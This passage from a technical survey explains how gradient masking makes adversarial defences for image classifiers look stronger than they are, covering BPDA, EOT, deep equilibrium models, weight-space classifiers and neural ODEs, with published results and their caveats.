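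**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence repeats a computation many times, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the repetitions. Fifty factors of 0.8 multiply to about 0.000014, and fifty factors of 1.25 multiply to about 70,000. Equilibrium models also repeat a computation many times, since they apply one layer until its state settles.

### Backward pass differentiable approximation

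Athalye and his colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that shatter gradients. The attacker uses the real defence in the forward pass but, when computing gradients, replaces the part that shatters them with a smooth substitute.

Many defences first clean the image with some function r and then pass it to an ordinary classifier f. If cleaning changes the image only slightly, then r(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the derivative of r as 1:

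∇f(r(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = r(x)

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies the resulting step to the uncleaned image. This gradient is approximate, but it is accurate enough for a sign step.

The real defence has to stay in the forward pass. Athalye and his colleagues found that using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes made their attack many times weaker on one defence and completely ineffective on another. They also found that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. For this reason, *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a defence that purifies images before classification, tests it against BPDA attacks with 20 and 200 steps.

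Thermometer encoding shows how much difference the substitute can make. This defence turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers attacked it with a version of PGD made for such codes, which left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with ramps in the backward pass and reduced the accuracy to 0%.

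The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced that figure to 30%, well below the result for adversarial training without the encoding. The network had learned to resist a weak attack, which gave it little protection against a stronger one.

### Expectation over transformation

For randomised defences, the attacker can use EOT, which averages the gradient over many random draws before each step. If t is a random transformation, then

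∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇f(tⱼ(x))

where E denotes the average over all possible transformations, and the sum runs over k random draws.

It matters that the attack averages the gradient draws before taking the sign. Suppose one component of the gradient is +9 in 20% of draws and −1 in the other 80%. Its average is +1, so the attack should increase that input. But an attack that uses one draw per step will decrease it four times out of five, and more steps will move it further in the wrong direction. With ten draws per step, the averaged component has the right sign about 62% of the time and the wrong sign about 11% of the time, and is zero otherwise. With 100 draws, it has the right sign more than 99% of the time. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) proves that training methods that follow the sign of a noisy gradient can also fail, not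 converging even on simple convex problems, partly because the sign discards the gradient's size.

Athalye and his colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to attack a defence that randomly resizes each image and pads it to 331 by 331 pixels, which allows more than 12,000 combinations of size and position. The defence's designers considered an attack over many combinations computationally impossible, and their strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of combinations, left the model with 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced this to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

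### The 2018 case study

Athalye and his colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without offering a certificate. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

| Defence | Main source of masking | Attack | Accuracy left |
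|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some random | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | BPDA | 55% |

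These figures cannot be used to rank the defences because they come from different datasets and perturbation limits. They describe each defence without any adversarial training that its designers added. The local intrinsic dimensionality paper proposed a way to detect adversarial examples and did not present it as a defence.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative model to clean an image by moving it towards the kind the classifier saw in training. For such defences, Athalye and his colleagues also proposed reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged, and searches over z, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the cleaning step. Reparameterisation would have defeated an ideal version of Defense-GAN, but the real one cleans images imperfectly, which disturbed the adversarial examples. BPDA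 only partly defeated Defense-GAN, succeeding on 45% of the images.

Only two defences did not rely on masking. Adversarial training, from Madry's group, kept 47% accuracy under attack, and a variant of it kept 15% at a smaller perturbation limit. Neither result contradicted the paper that introduced the defence.

### A test with rounded inputs

A recent test shows that standard attacks can still fail badly on shattered gradients. In *MoCo-EA*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) put a step in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier that rounded every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a multiple of 0.2. The model classified 7,510 of the 10,000 test images correctly.

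When changes are limited to 8/255, an attacker can push a colour value across a rounding threshold only if it is already within about 0.031 of one. If colour values were evenly spread, about 31% of them would be that close, and rounding would block changes to the rest. Each value that crosses a threshold changes by 0.2 by the time it reaches the classifier, which is 51 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with the attacker's limit of 8.

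Kim and colleagues compared standard attacks with MoCo-EA, an evolutionary search. It keeps a population of 30 altered images, favors those that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct class, then combines pairs of them and adds random mutations. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly before the attack that each attack caused to be misclassified, with an adversarially trained network for comparison.

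| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Network with rounded inputs |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 39.6 | 13.5 |
| AutoAttack | 40.3 | 0.0 |
| MoCo-EA | 40.5 | 53.8 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three attacks agree to within one percentage point. With rounded inputs, an evaluator using PGD would report a robust accuracy of about 65% over the whole test set, but the evolutionary search reduces this to about 35%. PGD's few successes probably come from its random starting points, since it cannot move from them when the gradient is zero.

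To combine two parents, MoCo-EA draws a curve between them and uses gradients to bend it towards higher loss. When the gradients are zero, the curve stays straight, so only selection, mixing and mutation can make progress.

AutoAttack's 0.0% success rate on CIFAR-10 is hard to explain. Zero gradients should not stop its Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and PGD succeeded on 13.5% of the images. In a similar test on 100 ImageNet images, AutoAttack and PGD each succeeded on 17%, and MoCo-EA succeeded on 32%. Kim and colleagues do not explain the CIFAR-10 result, which may reflect a fault in how they ran AutoAttack.

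The comparison also leaves out BPDA, although Athalye and his colleagues had already used it to defeat a defence that reduces the number of colour levels. The evolutionary search shows that PGD greatly overestimated robustness, but the images that survived the search may still be vulnerable.

### A differentiable front end

Masking can also occur in a model without rounding, randomness or a long chain of repeated computations. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of ordinary image classifiers. This front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which adds the input directly to the output and normally helps gradients pass through. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the training data and with a tiny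 learning rate of around 10⁻⁶.

The table below shows each classifier's accuracy in per cent with the front end. Without it, PGD reduced them all to about 0% accuracy. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. ViT stands for vision transformer, a newer design than ResNet.

| Classifier with front end | Clean | PGD | APGD and FAB | Square | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
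| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68 | 65 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70 | 68 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 0 |

The samples were small (500 images for each CIFAR dataset and 200 for ImageNet), but the gaps are much larger than the sampling error. Even with 50 steps and five restarts, PGD reduced accuracy only slightly below its clean level.

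Boytsov and his colleagues broke the models by exploiting the fact that the front end hardly changes the image. Their version of BPDA ignores the front end when computing gradients, using only the gradient of the original classifier, and it needed only 10 steps with five restarts. They also succeeded with a transfer attack, making adversarial examples for the classifier alone and then running them through the complete model.

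The researchers checked whether numerical faults could explain the results. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and the share of very small values was modest with and without the front end. But the front end produced more extreme gradient values, by a factor of 10 to 100.

A transformation that barely changes an image can still make the gradient inaccurate, as an example with one input shows. Let r(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x), with x on a scale from 0 to 1. The output never differs from the input by more than 0.001, or about a quarter of one colour step. But the derivative is 1 + 10 cos(10,000x), which swings between −9 and 11. It has the wrong sign at about 47% of points, since a PGD step of 2/255 always moves the output in the same direction as the input. BPDA avoids this problem by treating the derivative as 1.

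The extreme gradient values are consistent with such an effect but don't prove it. The training method may have encouraged it, since a front end trained against PGD can lower its training loss by giving PGD misleading gradients instead of removing the model's weaknesses.

Square Attack would have exposed the weakness of most of these single models in a full AutoAttack run. Boytsov and his colleagues then built ensembles of three models, each with its own front end, and had the system pick one at random for each query. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 ensemble kept 74% accuracy under Square Attack and 70% under APGD with EOT followed by Square Attack, but only 3% under BPDA. Random switching hampers Square Attack because a change in the scores may come from a different model rather than from the altered patch. EOT averages out the switching, but the average gradient can still be misleading if every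 model's gradients are.

The most extreme result came from CIFAR-10 classifiers that had first undergone adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 2/255. A random ensemble of these classifiers, with front ends added, kept 90.8% accuracy under APGD with EOT and Square Attack, but only 18.2% under the transfer attack. The single-model version kept 92.4% under APGD, and FAB broke no more images, although its designers had presented it as resistant to gradient masking.

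Randomness alone does not explain these failures. Plain PGD reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers without front ends to 2%. An ensemble of three different adversarially trained architectures kept about 65% accuracy under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced this to slightly below the average for the individual models.

Following AutoAttack's advice can make the evaluation of a randomised model less reliable. The program prints a warning, which Boytsov and his colleagues consider easy to miss, and recommends a version for random defences. That version contains only APGD with EOT, so an evaluator who uses it does not run Square Attack.

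### Randomness and masking together

Some defences require several corrections to the attack at once. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and makes predictions from several of its layers. An operator called CrossMax then rescales these predictions and, for each class, keeps the third-highest score across the layers.

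The table shows how robust accuracy fell on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 as Zhang and colleagues improved their attack. From the third row on, each attack builds on the one in the row above.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| + replace CrossMax with an average while searching | 32.6% |
| + EOT | 27.5% |
| + more random draws, a different loss and other adjustments | 11.3% |

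The extra PGD steps helped somewhat, probably because they averaged out some of the randomness. The largest improvement came from removing CrossMax during the search and then testing the resulting images on the real defence. Unlike in the 2018 cases, a substitute worked in both the forward and backward passes.

The defence's designers had offered its gradients as evidence of robustness. For example, when they altered a blank image to make the model classify it as a cat, with no limit on the size of the changes, the result had recognisable cat-like features. Many robust models behave this way, but this one did too, even though its robust accuracy was about 11%.

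## Why can deep equilibrium models look more robust than they are?

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) applies one layer repeatedly until its state stops changing, then classifies the image from that state. The usual formula for its gradient assumes that the state has stopped changing. If the program halts earlier, the formula doesn't match what the model computed, and an attack that relies on it may change the image in the wrong direction.

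### The fixed point and the solver

An ordinary network passes an image through a fixed stack of layers. A DEQ has a single layer f, which takes the current state z and the image x and returns a new state. The model looks for a state z* that the layer leaves unchanged:

z* = f(z*, x)

This state is a fixed point, or equilibrium. A small classification head then turns z* into class scores.

A numerical solver searches for the fixed point. The simplest solver starts from zero and applies f repeatedly, while faster ones, such as Broyden's method, use earlier states to choose the next one. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) explains that these solvers stop when the difference between f(z, x) and z falls below a set tolerance, or when they reach a maximum number of steps. If a solver stops because it reached the maximum,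 the classification head receives the last state, even if it is far from an equilibrium.

The solver in a general DEQ isn't guaranteed to succeed. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) points out that applying f repeatedly is certain to converge if f is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a fixed factor. The layers of ordinary DEQs generally don't meet this condition. For example, one normalisation step in a common design divides by the spread of a group of values, and with typical settings it can magnify a difference up to about 300 times.

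Researchers at first expected DEQs to resist small changes to the input, because a fixed point can act as an attractor that pulls nearby states towards it. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) notes that experiments contradicted this. An attractor corrects errors in the state while the image stays the same, but an attacker changes the image, which moves the attractor. If the layer is z → 0.9z + x, an error in the state shrinks by 10% at each step, but the fixed point is 10x, so it moves ten times as far as the input.

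### Implicit differentiation

Ordinary backpropagation would have to store every state that the solver visits. DEQs avoid this by differentiating the fixed-point equation itself. If the image changes by a small amount dx, the equilibrium must move by an amount dz that keeps the equation true:

dz = J dz + K dx, so dz = (I − J)⁻¹ K dx

Here J holds the derivatives of the layer's output with respect to the state, K holds its derivatives with respect to the image, both taken at z*, and I is the identity matrix. The gradient of the loss is therefore

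∇ₓL = Kᵀ (I − Jᵀ)⁻¹ ∇_z L

Inverting the matrix would take a lot of computation, so the program uses a second solver to find the vector u that satisfies u = Jᵀu + ∇_z L, and returns Kᵀu. This method needs only the final state, so its memory use does not grow with the number of solver steps.

The formula is exact only if z* is a true fixed point and the second solver also converges. It leaves out the starting state, the solver and the number of steps. These don't matter at a true equilibrium, because small changes to the path would have led to the same point, but the model's output depends on the path when z* is not an equilibrium.

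The alternative, unrolling, treats each solver step as a layer and differentiates through the steps. Unrolling every step gives the exact derivative of the calculation the program ran, but memory use grows with the number of steps.

### A scalar example

Let the state and the input each be a single number, and let the layer be z → az + bx with a = −1.5. The solver starts at 0 and stops after two steps:

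- after one step, z = bx;
- after two steps, z = −1.5bx + bx = −0.5bx.

The real derivative of the output is −0.5b, but the implicit formula gives +0.4b because the fixed point is bx/(1 − a) = 0.4bx. If b is positive and the loss rises with z, an attacker who uses the formula will increase x, which lowers both the output and the loss. The sign is wrong at every step of PGD, so a longer attack does not help. Differentiating through both solver steps gives the correct −0.5b, so the attack decreases x and raises the loss.

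Running the solver for more steps would not help, because each step multiplies the difference from the fixed point by −1.5. After n steps the real derivative is 0.4b(1 − (−1.5)ⁿ), which is 1.75b after three steps, about −1.6b after four and about −9.9b after eight. The implicit formula therefore has the right sign after an odd number of steps and the wrong sign after an even number.

Stopping early can also reverse the gradient's sign even when the iteration would converge. For example, suppose a state has two parts, p and q, with updates p → 0.9p + x and q → x, and the loss is p − 4q. At the fixed point, p = 10x and q = x, so the gradient with respect to x is +6. After two steps from zero, p is only 1.9x while q is already x, so the gradient is −2.1. The sign is correct from the fifth step onwards.

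### A solver that had not converged

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2023) reports this failure in a DEQ with about 10 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. The team trained it on adversarial images generated by ten-step PGD with the implicit gradient and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The forward solver ran for eight steps and the backward solver for seven. To check for convergence, the team divided the size of f(z, x) − z by the size of f(z, x). This relative error is zero at a fixed point, but it stayed above 0.75 throughout the solve.

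The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent. Its clean accuracy was 78.24%.

| Attack | Implicit gradient | Unrolled gradient | No gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.97 | 37.07 | – |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 80.10 | 36.39 | – |
| Square Attack | – | – | 5.95 |

Accuracy under PGD with the implicit gradient was higher than accuracy on the unaltered images, which is impossible for true robust accuracy. The attack must have corrected the model's answer on at least 1.73% of the images. Using 1,000 steps instead of ten raised accuracy slightly further, as expected if the same important gradient signs were wrong at each step.

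The unrolled gradient worked far better but was still only an approximation. It starts from the solver's final state, treats that state as a constant, and differentiates through a few further applications of the layer:

z ← (1 − λ)z + λf(z, x)

Setting λ below 1 damps the iteration by making each step smaller. Unrolling only part of the solve uses less memory than unrolling all of it, but leaves out the image's influence on the state from which the unrolling starts. At most 5.95% of the images survived Square Attack, so at least 31% of the test set withstood the unrolled attack but was still vulnerable.

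Adversarial training probably encouraged the fault, as it may have in the denoising front ends described earlier. Yang and colleagues tracked the spectral radius of J, which corresponds to |a| in the scalar example, while training a similar DEQ. The spectral radius rose far above 1 after the 65th saved version of the model, although accuracy under the standard attack was above 60%. In a DEQ trained with unrolled gradients instead, it stayed around or below 1. They also raised the penalty on large values in J to up to eight times its usual weight, but the relative errors remained above 0.6.

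Giving the solver more steps during training did restore convergence. The next table compares the two gradients on five DEQs, each under ten-step PGD.

| Gradient used in training | Solver steps, forward and backward | Clean | PGD, implicit | PGD, unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 8 and 7 | 78.24 | 79.97 | 37.07 |
| Implicit | 18 and 20 | 73.16 | 39.92 | 40.00 |
| Implicit | 30 and 30 | 81.17 | 41.51 | 37.12 |
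| Implicit | 50 and 50 | 73.51 | 37.29 | 36.70 |
| Unrolled | 8 and 7 | 78.03 | 48.03 | 42.67 |

With 18 and 20 steps, the two gradients gave almost the same result, and Square Attack was weaker than PGD, leaving 47.20% accuracy. This is good evidence that the failure to reach equilibrium caused the 43-point discrepancy in the first row. Longer solves slowed training, from 28.3 images a second with the shortest to 5.3 with the longest.

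The model in the last row reached a relative error of 0.04 in eight steps, but its two PGD figures still differ by 5.4 points. Raising the number of backward steps to 20 lowered its accuracy under the implicit attack by only about one point, so an unfinished backward solve explains little of the difference. A second kind of gradient is therefore still necessary even when the relative error is small.

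### Attacks on intermediate states

Another form of masking remains even when the solver converges. Every state that the solver visits has the same shape as the final one, so the classification head can take any of them as input. When Yang and colleagues classified from intermediate states under PGD with the unrolled gradient, the best intermediate state was more accurate than the final state in all five models. The largest difference was in the DEQ with 50 solver steps, where an early state had 73.93% accuracy and the final state had 36.70%.

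Stopping the solver early can look like an effective, low-compute defence because the attack used gradients for the final state, while the classifier reads an earlier one. As the example with p and q shows, a gradient for the final state can have the wrong sign for an earlier state. To test the defence fairly, an attacker has to target the state that the classifier reads.

The team developed two ways to estimate the gradient at an intermediate state zₙ. The first, the simultaneous adjoint, runs the gradient calculation alongside the forward solve. Broyden's method keeps a running estimate B of the inverse of J − I and uses it to choose the next state. The attack uses the same estimate to update a second sequence u, which also starts at zero. Leaving out matrix transposes, the update is

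uₙ₊₁ = uₙ − βBₙ( Jₙuₙ + ∇_z L(zₙ) − uₙ )

where β is a step size. The bracket measures how far u is from satisfying the equation used in implicit differentiation, with the current state in place of the equilibrium. Multiplying u by the layer's derivatives with respect to the image gives an estimated gradient at each solver step. In tests on the DEQ trained with unrolled gradients, uₙ₊₁ always produced the strongest attack on zₙ, the state from which it had just been calculated.

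The second method, unrolled intermediates, treats zₙ as a constant and differentiates through a few damped steps that start there. The best starting state can differ from the state under attack. The third state was most vulnerable to a gradient unrolled one step from the first state, while unrolling from the third state itself gave a weak attack. The team's explanation is that a change to the image also has to pass through the later solver steps before it does enough damage.

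They tested these attacks on the ordinary final state and on two defences. Early exit uses the state that had the highest accuracy under standard PGD on a separate set of images. The ensemble defence uses the average of all the states. The attacker can likewise average the gradients from all the states. Each attack column below shows robust accuracy in per cent under ten-step PGD, using whichever of the two methods gave the lower figure.

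| Model | State read by the classifier | Clean | Final-state gradient | One intermediate gradient | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled training, 8 and 7 steps | Final | 78.03 | 42.67 | 59.49 | 51.52 |
| | Early exit | 79.57 | 51.90 | 29.38 | 34.20 |
| | Ensemble | 79.67 | 49.02 | 52.43 | 47.12 |
| Implicit training, 50 and 50 steps | Final | 73.51 | 36.70 | 69.29 | 43.70 |
| | Early exit | 86.98 | 73.93 | 12.44 | 26.22 |
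| | Ensemble | 75.12 | 39.18 | 68.83 | 45.06 |

Early exit made both models less robust than reading the final state. In the 50-step model, it appeared to double robust accuracy under the final-state attack, but the intermediate attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.44%. The way the defence chooses its state contributes to this overestimate, because a designer who picks the state that does best against a mismatched attack is likely to pick one for which that attack's gradient is especially misleading.

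The ensemble defence raised the lowest accuracy under attack from 42.67% to 47.12% in one model and from 36.70% to 39.18% in the other. These gains may be overstated. The team chose the intermediate attacks for their effect on early exit, and their averaged attack combines the gradients of separate losses instead of differentiating the loss at the averaged state. They also reported accuracy under the single strongest attack for each defence. Combining the attacks image by image could have lowered these accuracies but not raised them.

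As a control, Yang and colleagues attacked a DEQ that they had trained without adversarial examples. Standard PGD reduced its accuracy from 92.53% to 0.00%. Attacks with unrolled gradients also reduced accuracy to 0.00% for the final state and the ensemble, and to 1.31% with early exit. The DEQ architecture therefore gave no measurable robustness by itself, and it did not automatically mask gradients. But we cannot conclude from this control that the new attacks are stronger, because standard PGD also reduced accuracy to zero. The three versions of the simultaneous adjoint attack did worse than standard PGD on the final state, leaving accuracy between 3.69% and 11.45%.

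### Later evaluations

In a follow-up study, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) searched more widely for intermediate attacks. They unrolled from each of the eight solver states for one to nine steps, with λ set to 0.5 or 1, which gave 144 versions of ten-step PGD. They reported the lowest accuracy across all versions.

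They used the search to test two additions to DEQs that already had early exit. One adjusts the image during the solve to make the model's prediction less uncertain. The other calculates the training loss at randomly chosen intermediate states. The table shows robust accuracy with and without both additions, for models trained on PGD examples and with TRADES.

| Training | Additions | PGD on the final state | Strongest of the 144 attacks |
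|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | None | 50.55 | 49.45 |
| PGD examples | Both | 54.91 | 49.22 |
| TRADES | None | 51.92 | 50.46 |
| TRADES | Both | 56.09 | 55.18 |

For the models trained on PGD examples, the additions seem to gain 4.4 points when the attack targets the final state, but they lose 0.2 points under the stronger attacks. With TRADES, a gain remains under all 144 attacks, although AutoAttack reduced it to about 1.2 points. Across all eight models in the comparison, the search lowered the estimate by 0.9 to 5.7 points.

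The most effective settings differed from those in the earlier work. On the TRADES model with both additions, the strongest attack unrolled five steps from the third state. Damping with λ = 0.5 always beat λ = 1. Reusing the earlier settings of one undamped step from the first state would have given a weaker attack, so evaluators have to search for the best settings for each model.

Newer DEQ designs address convergence. Sato and Iiduka limited the size of each operation in the layer so that the forward and backward iterations are both contractions, which made their model up to 4.75 times faster on CIFAR-10 but slightly less accurate. They also mention a 2025 design with a reversible solver, which allows ordinary backpropagation. These changes remove a cause of wrong gradients, but a contraction can still converge slowly. If each step shrinks the distance to the fixed point by only 10%, eight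 steps can leave 43% of it. The contraction also limits only the effect of changes in the state while the image is held fixed, so it does not certify robustness to changes in the image.

### Weight-space classifiers

Implicit gradients can fail in the same way in other models that solve a problem for each input. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025) studied models that first fit a small neural network to each image that maps a pixel's coordinates to its brightness. Fitting adjusts a vector of 512 numbers over ten optimisation steps, and this vector is the classifier's only input. An attacker has to work out how changing a pixel would alter the fitted vector.

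One option is to unroll the optimisation. Another is to differentiate the condition that the gradient of the fitting error is zero at a perfect fit. Like the DEQ formula, the second option assumes that the inner process has finished.

The team tested both options without adversarial training, using 100 steps of PGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a perturbation limit of 16/256.

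| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 89.1 |
| Implicit differentiation | 92.6 | 74.5 |
| Unrolling all ten steps | 86.6 | 54.0 |
| Unrolling only five steps | 82.5 | 44.0 |
| Unrolling ten steps in two segments of five | 82.1 | 43.8 |
| AutoAttack | 90.2 | 35.1 |
| BPDA | 8.7 | 16.0 |

On Fashion-MNIST, attacks using implicit differentiation left accuracy about 20 to 31 points higher than unrolled attacks did. Shor and colleagues attribute this to the short optimisation, which rarely reaches a point where the gradient is zero. The implicit formula then describes the ideal solution instead of the ten steps the model runs. However, the implicit attack also fitted each image with a different optimiser, L-BFGS, for up to 20 iterations, so some of its weakness may come from attacking a different fitting process.

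Unrolling all ten steps was less effective than stopping the gradient after five. The team attributes this to vanishing gradients in the longer chain. The exact gradient of a computation is therefore not always the most useful one for an attack.

They conclude that these classifiers are inherently robust to gradient-based white-box attacks, but BPDA is such an attack, and in their own tests it reduced accuracy to below 17% on both datasets. The BPDA result also needs checking. They say they replaced the derivative of the fitting step with the identity, but the identity does not directly connect an image of 784 pixels to a vector of 512 numbers. Accuracy on MNIST also fell only from 9.5% to 7.6% as the limit grew eightfold, from 4/256 to 32/256, whereas a larger limit usually helps an attacker much more.

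Yang, Pang and Liu found that the implicit gradient could hide almost all of a DEQ's weakness, and that unrolling exposed much of it. Shor and colleagues nevertheless cite them as showing that an effective evaluation of DEQs requires implicit differentiation.

### Certificates for monotone DEQs

Robustness certificates don't require choosing a gradient. Most certificates for DEQs apply to monotone DEQs, in which the layer's weights are restricted so that each image has exactly one fixed point and a suitable solver always converges to it. The output then depends only on the image, so a verifier can analyze the fixed point without following the solver's path.

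*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) presents Craft, a verifier for deep equilibrium models. Craft represents many states as one geometric region and applies the layer to the whole region, allowing for every permitted version of the image. When the new region lies inside the previous one, it must contain the fixed points of all the permitted images. Craft can then tighten the region and check whether the correct class has the highest score everywhere in it. The guarantee applies to the exact fixed point, so the model's own solver has to run until any remaining error is negligible.

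The team tested several networks on the first 100 test images of each dataset. The true number of robust images lies between the values in the last two columns.

| Network | Limit | Correct | Survived PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2/255 | 55 | 32 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 2/255 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.05 | 97 | 80 | 68 |
| MNIST, smallest fully connected | 0.05 | 99 | 70 | 36 |

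On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, PGD can have missed at most three vulnerable images. This bound is much firmer evidence than agreement between two attacks, and it shows that PGD can work well on a DEQ with a true equilibrium. For the smallest MNIST network the gap is 34 images, and the data don't show whether the attack missed vulnerable images or the verifier failed to certify robust ones. These networks are small, and the CIFAR-10 perturbation limit is a quarter of the usual 8/255.

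*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) likewise reports small gaps between its certified limits on a network's sensitivity and the greatest sensitivity that attacks found.

Deep equilibrium models (DEQs) trained for certification can reach about the same certified accuracy as conventional networks. Li, Wang and Lin (2022), in *CerDEQ*, report a certified error of 64.72% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or a certified accuracy of 35.28%. Melis and colleagues' conventional network, described earlier, reached 35.84%. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, also found DEQs comparable to conventional networks of similar size. They computed upper and lower bounds on the state by solving a second fixed-point equation, and designed the layer so that this equation always has exactly one solution. Neither result supports the higher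 figures for general DEQs under attack, because the certificates hold only for models built and trained to allow them.

Randomised smoothing works with general DEQs, but it certifies the vote over noisy copies of an image rather than the DEQ's own answer, and it guarantees robustness only within L2 limits. Gao and colleagues needed 12.89 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 88.33 seconds for one ImageNet image. They sped up certification by up to seven times by starting each solve from the solution for the previous noisy copy. This makes the votes depend on one another, which can create false confidence. In the extreme case, a solver that returned its starting state would repeat the first vote thousands of times. Gao and colleagues therefore reran a sample of the solves from zero and reduced the vote count according to how often the answers disagreed.

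## Why do attacks on neural ODEs depend on the numerical solver?

A neural ODE transforms an image by solving a differential equation. The numerical solver sets the steps of this calculation, and a small change to the image can change them. To save memory, many programs compute gradients along a reconstructed path that may differ from the one the model followed. Both effects can lead a gradient-based attack to change the image in the wrong direction.

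### From layers to a differential equation

A residual network, a common type of image classifier, adds a correction to its state at every layer: z → z + f(z). Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced the separate layers with continuous change:

dz/dt = f(z, t), starting from z(0) and ending at z(T)

The starting state z(0) is the image or features extracted from it, and f is a neural network that gives the state's rate of change. Time t corresponds to depth. A residual layer corresponds to one step of Euler's method, which follows the current rate of change for one unit of time.

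An adaptive solver chooses its own step sizes. A popular one, Dopri5, computes two answers for each proposed step, one more accurate than the other, and uses their difference to estimate the error. Let err be this estimate divided by the permitted error. If err is at most 1, the solver accepts the step; otherwise it tries again with a smaller one. With a typical safety factor of 0.9, the next step size is

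h_new = 0.9 · h · err^(−1/5)

within limits on how fast the step can grow or shrink. Since err depends on the state, the steps depend on the image. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, recorded the steps during PGD attacks. With an error tolerance of 0.1, the first step shrank from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 iterations. With a tolerance of 0.001, the solver went from three steps to four.

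The solver's output stays close to the true solution, but its slope can still be far off, as with the denoising front end described earlier. The output can jump slightly when the number of steps changes, and the gradient doesn't include the jump. Between jumps, the image also affects the output through the step sizes. Programs that treat the steps as fixed ignore this effect. Differentiating through the step-size formula includes it, but the derivative of 0.9 · err^(−1/5) grows in magnitude from about 0.2 at err = 1 to about 700 at err = 0.001.

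Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* that differentiating through the solver's rejected steps lengthens the chain of derivatives, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. Their method saves the accepted steps and states and differentiates only through those.

### The adjoint method

As with equilibrium models, ordinary backpropagation needs more memory for every solver step. The adjoint method, which Chen and colleagues used for neural ODEs, avoids this by solving a second differential equation. Let a(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at time t. It satisfies

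da/dt = −aᵀ ∂f/∂z

The program computes a(T) from the loss, solves this equation backwards to find a(0), and uses a(0) to obtain the input gradient. Evaluating ∂f/∂z requires the earlier states, which the program recovers by solving the original equation backwards from z(T). Memory use therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps. In one comparison, *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) reports memory use of 1,879 MiB for the adjoint method and 15,954 MiB for direct backpropagation, which ran out of memory in another configuration.

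However, the recovered states can be wrong. *ANODE* (Gholami, Keutzer and Biros, 2019) gives the example dz/dt = −100z. Solving this equation forwards is easy because errors shrink, but solving it backwards magnifies them. Keeping both directions accurate to 1% over one unit of time takes about 200,000 steps.

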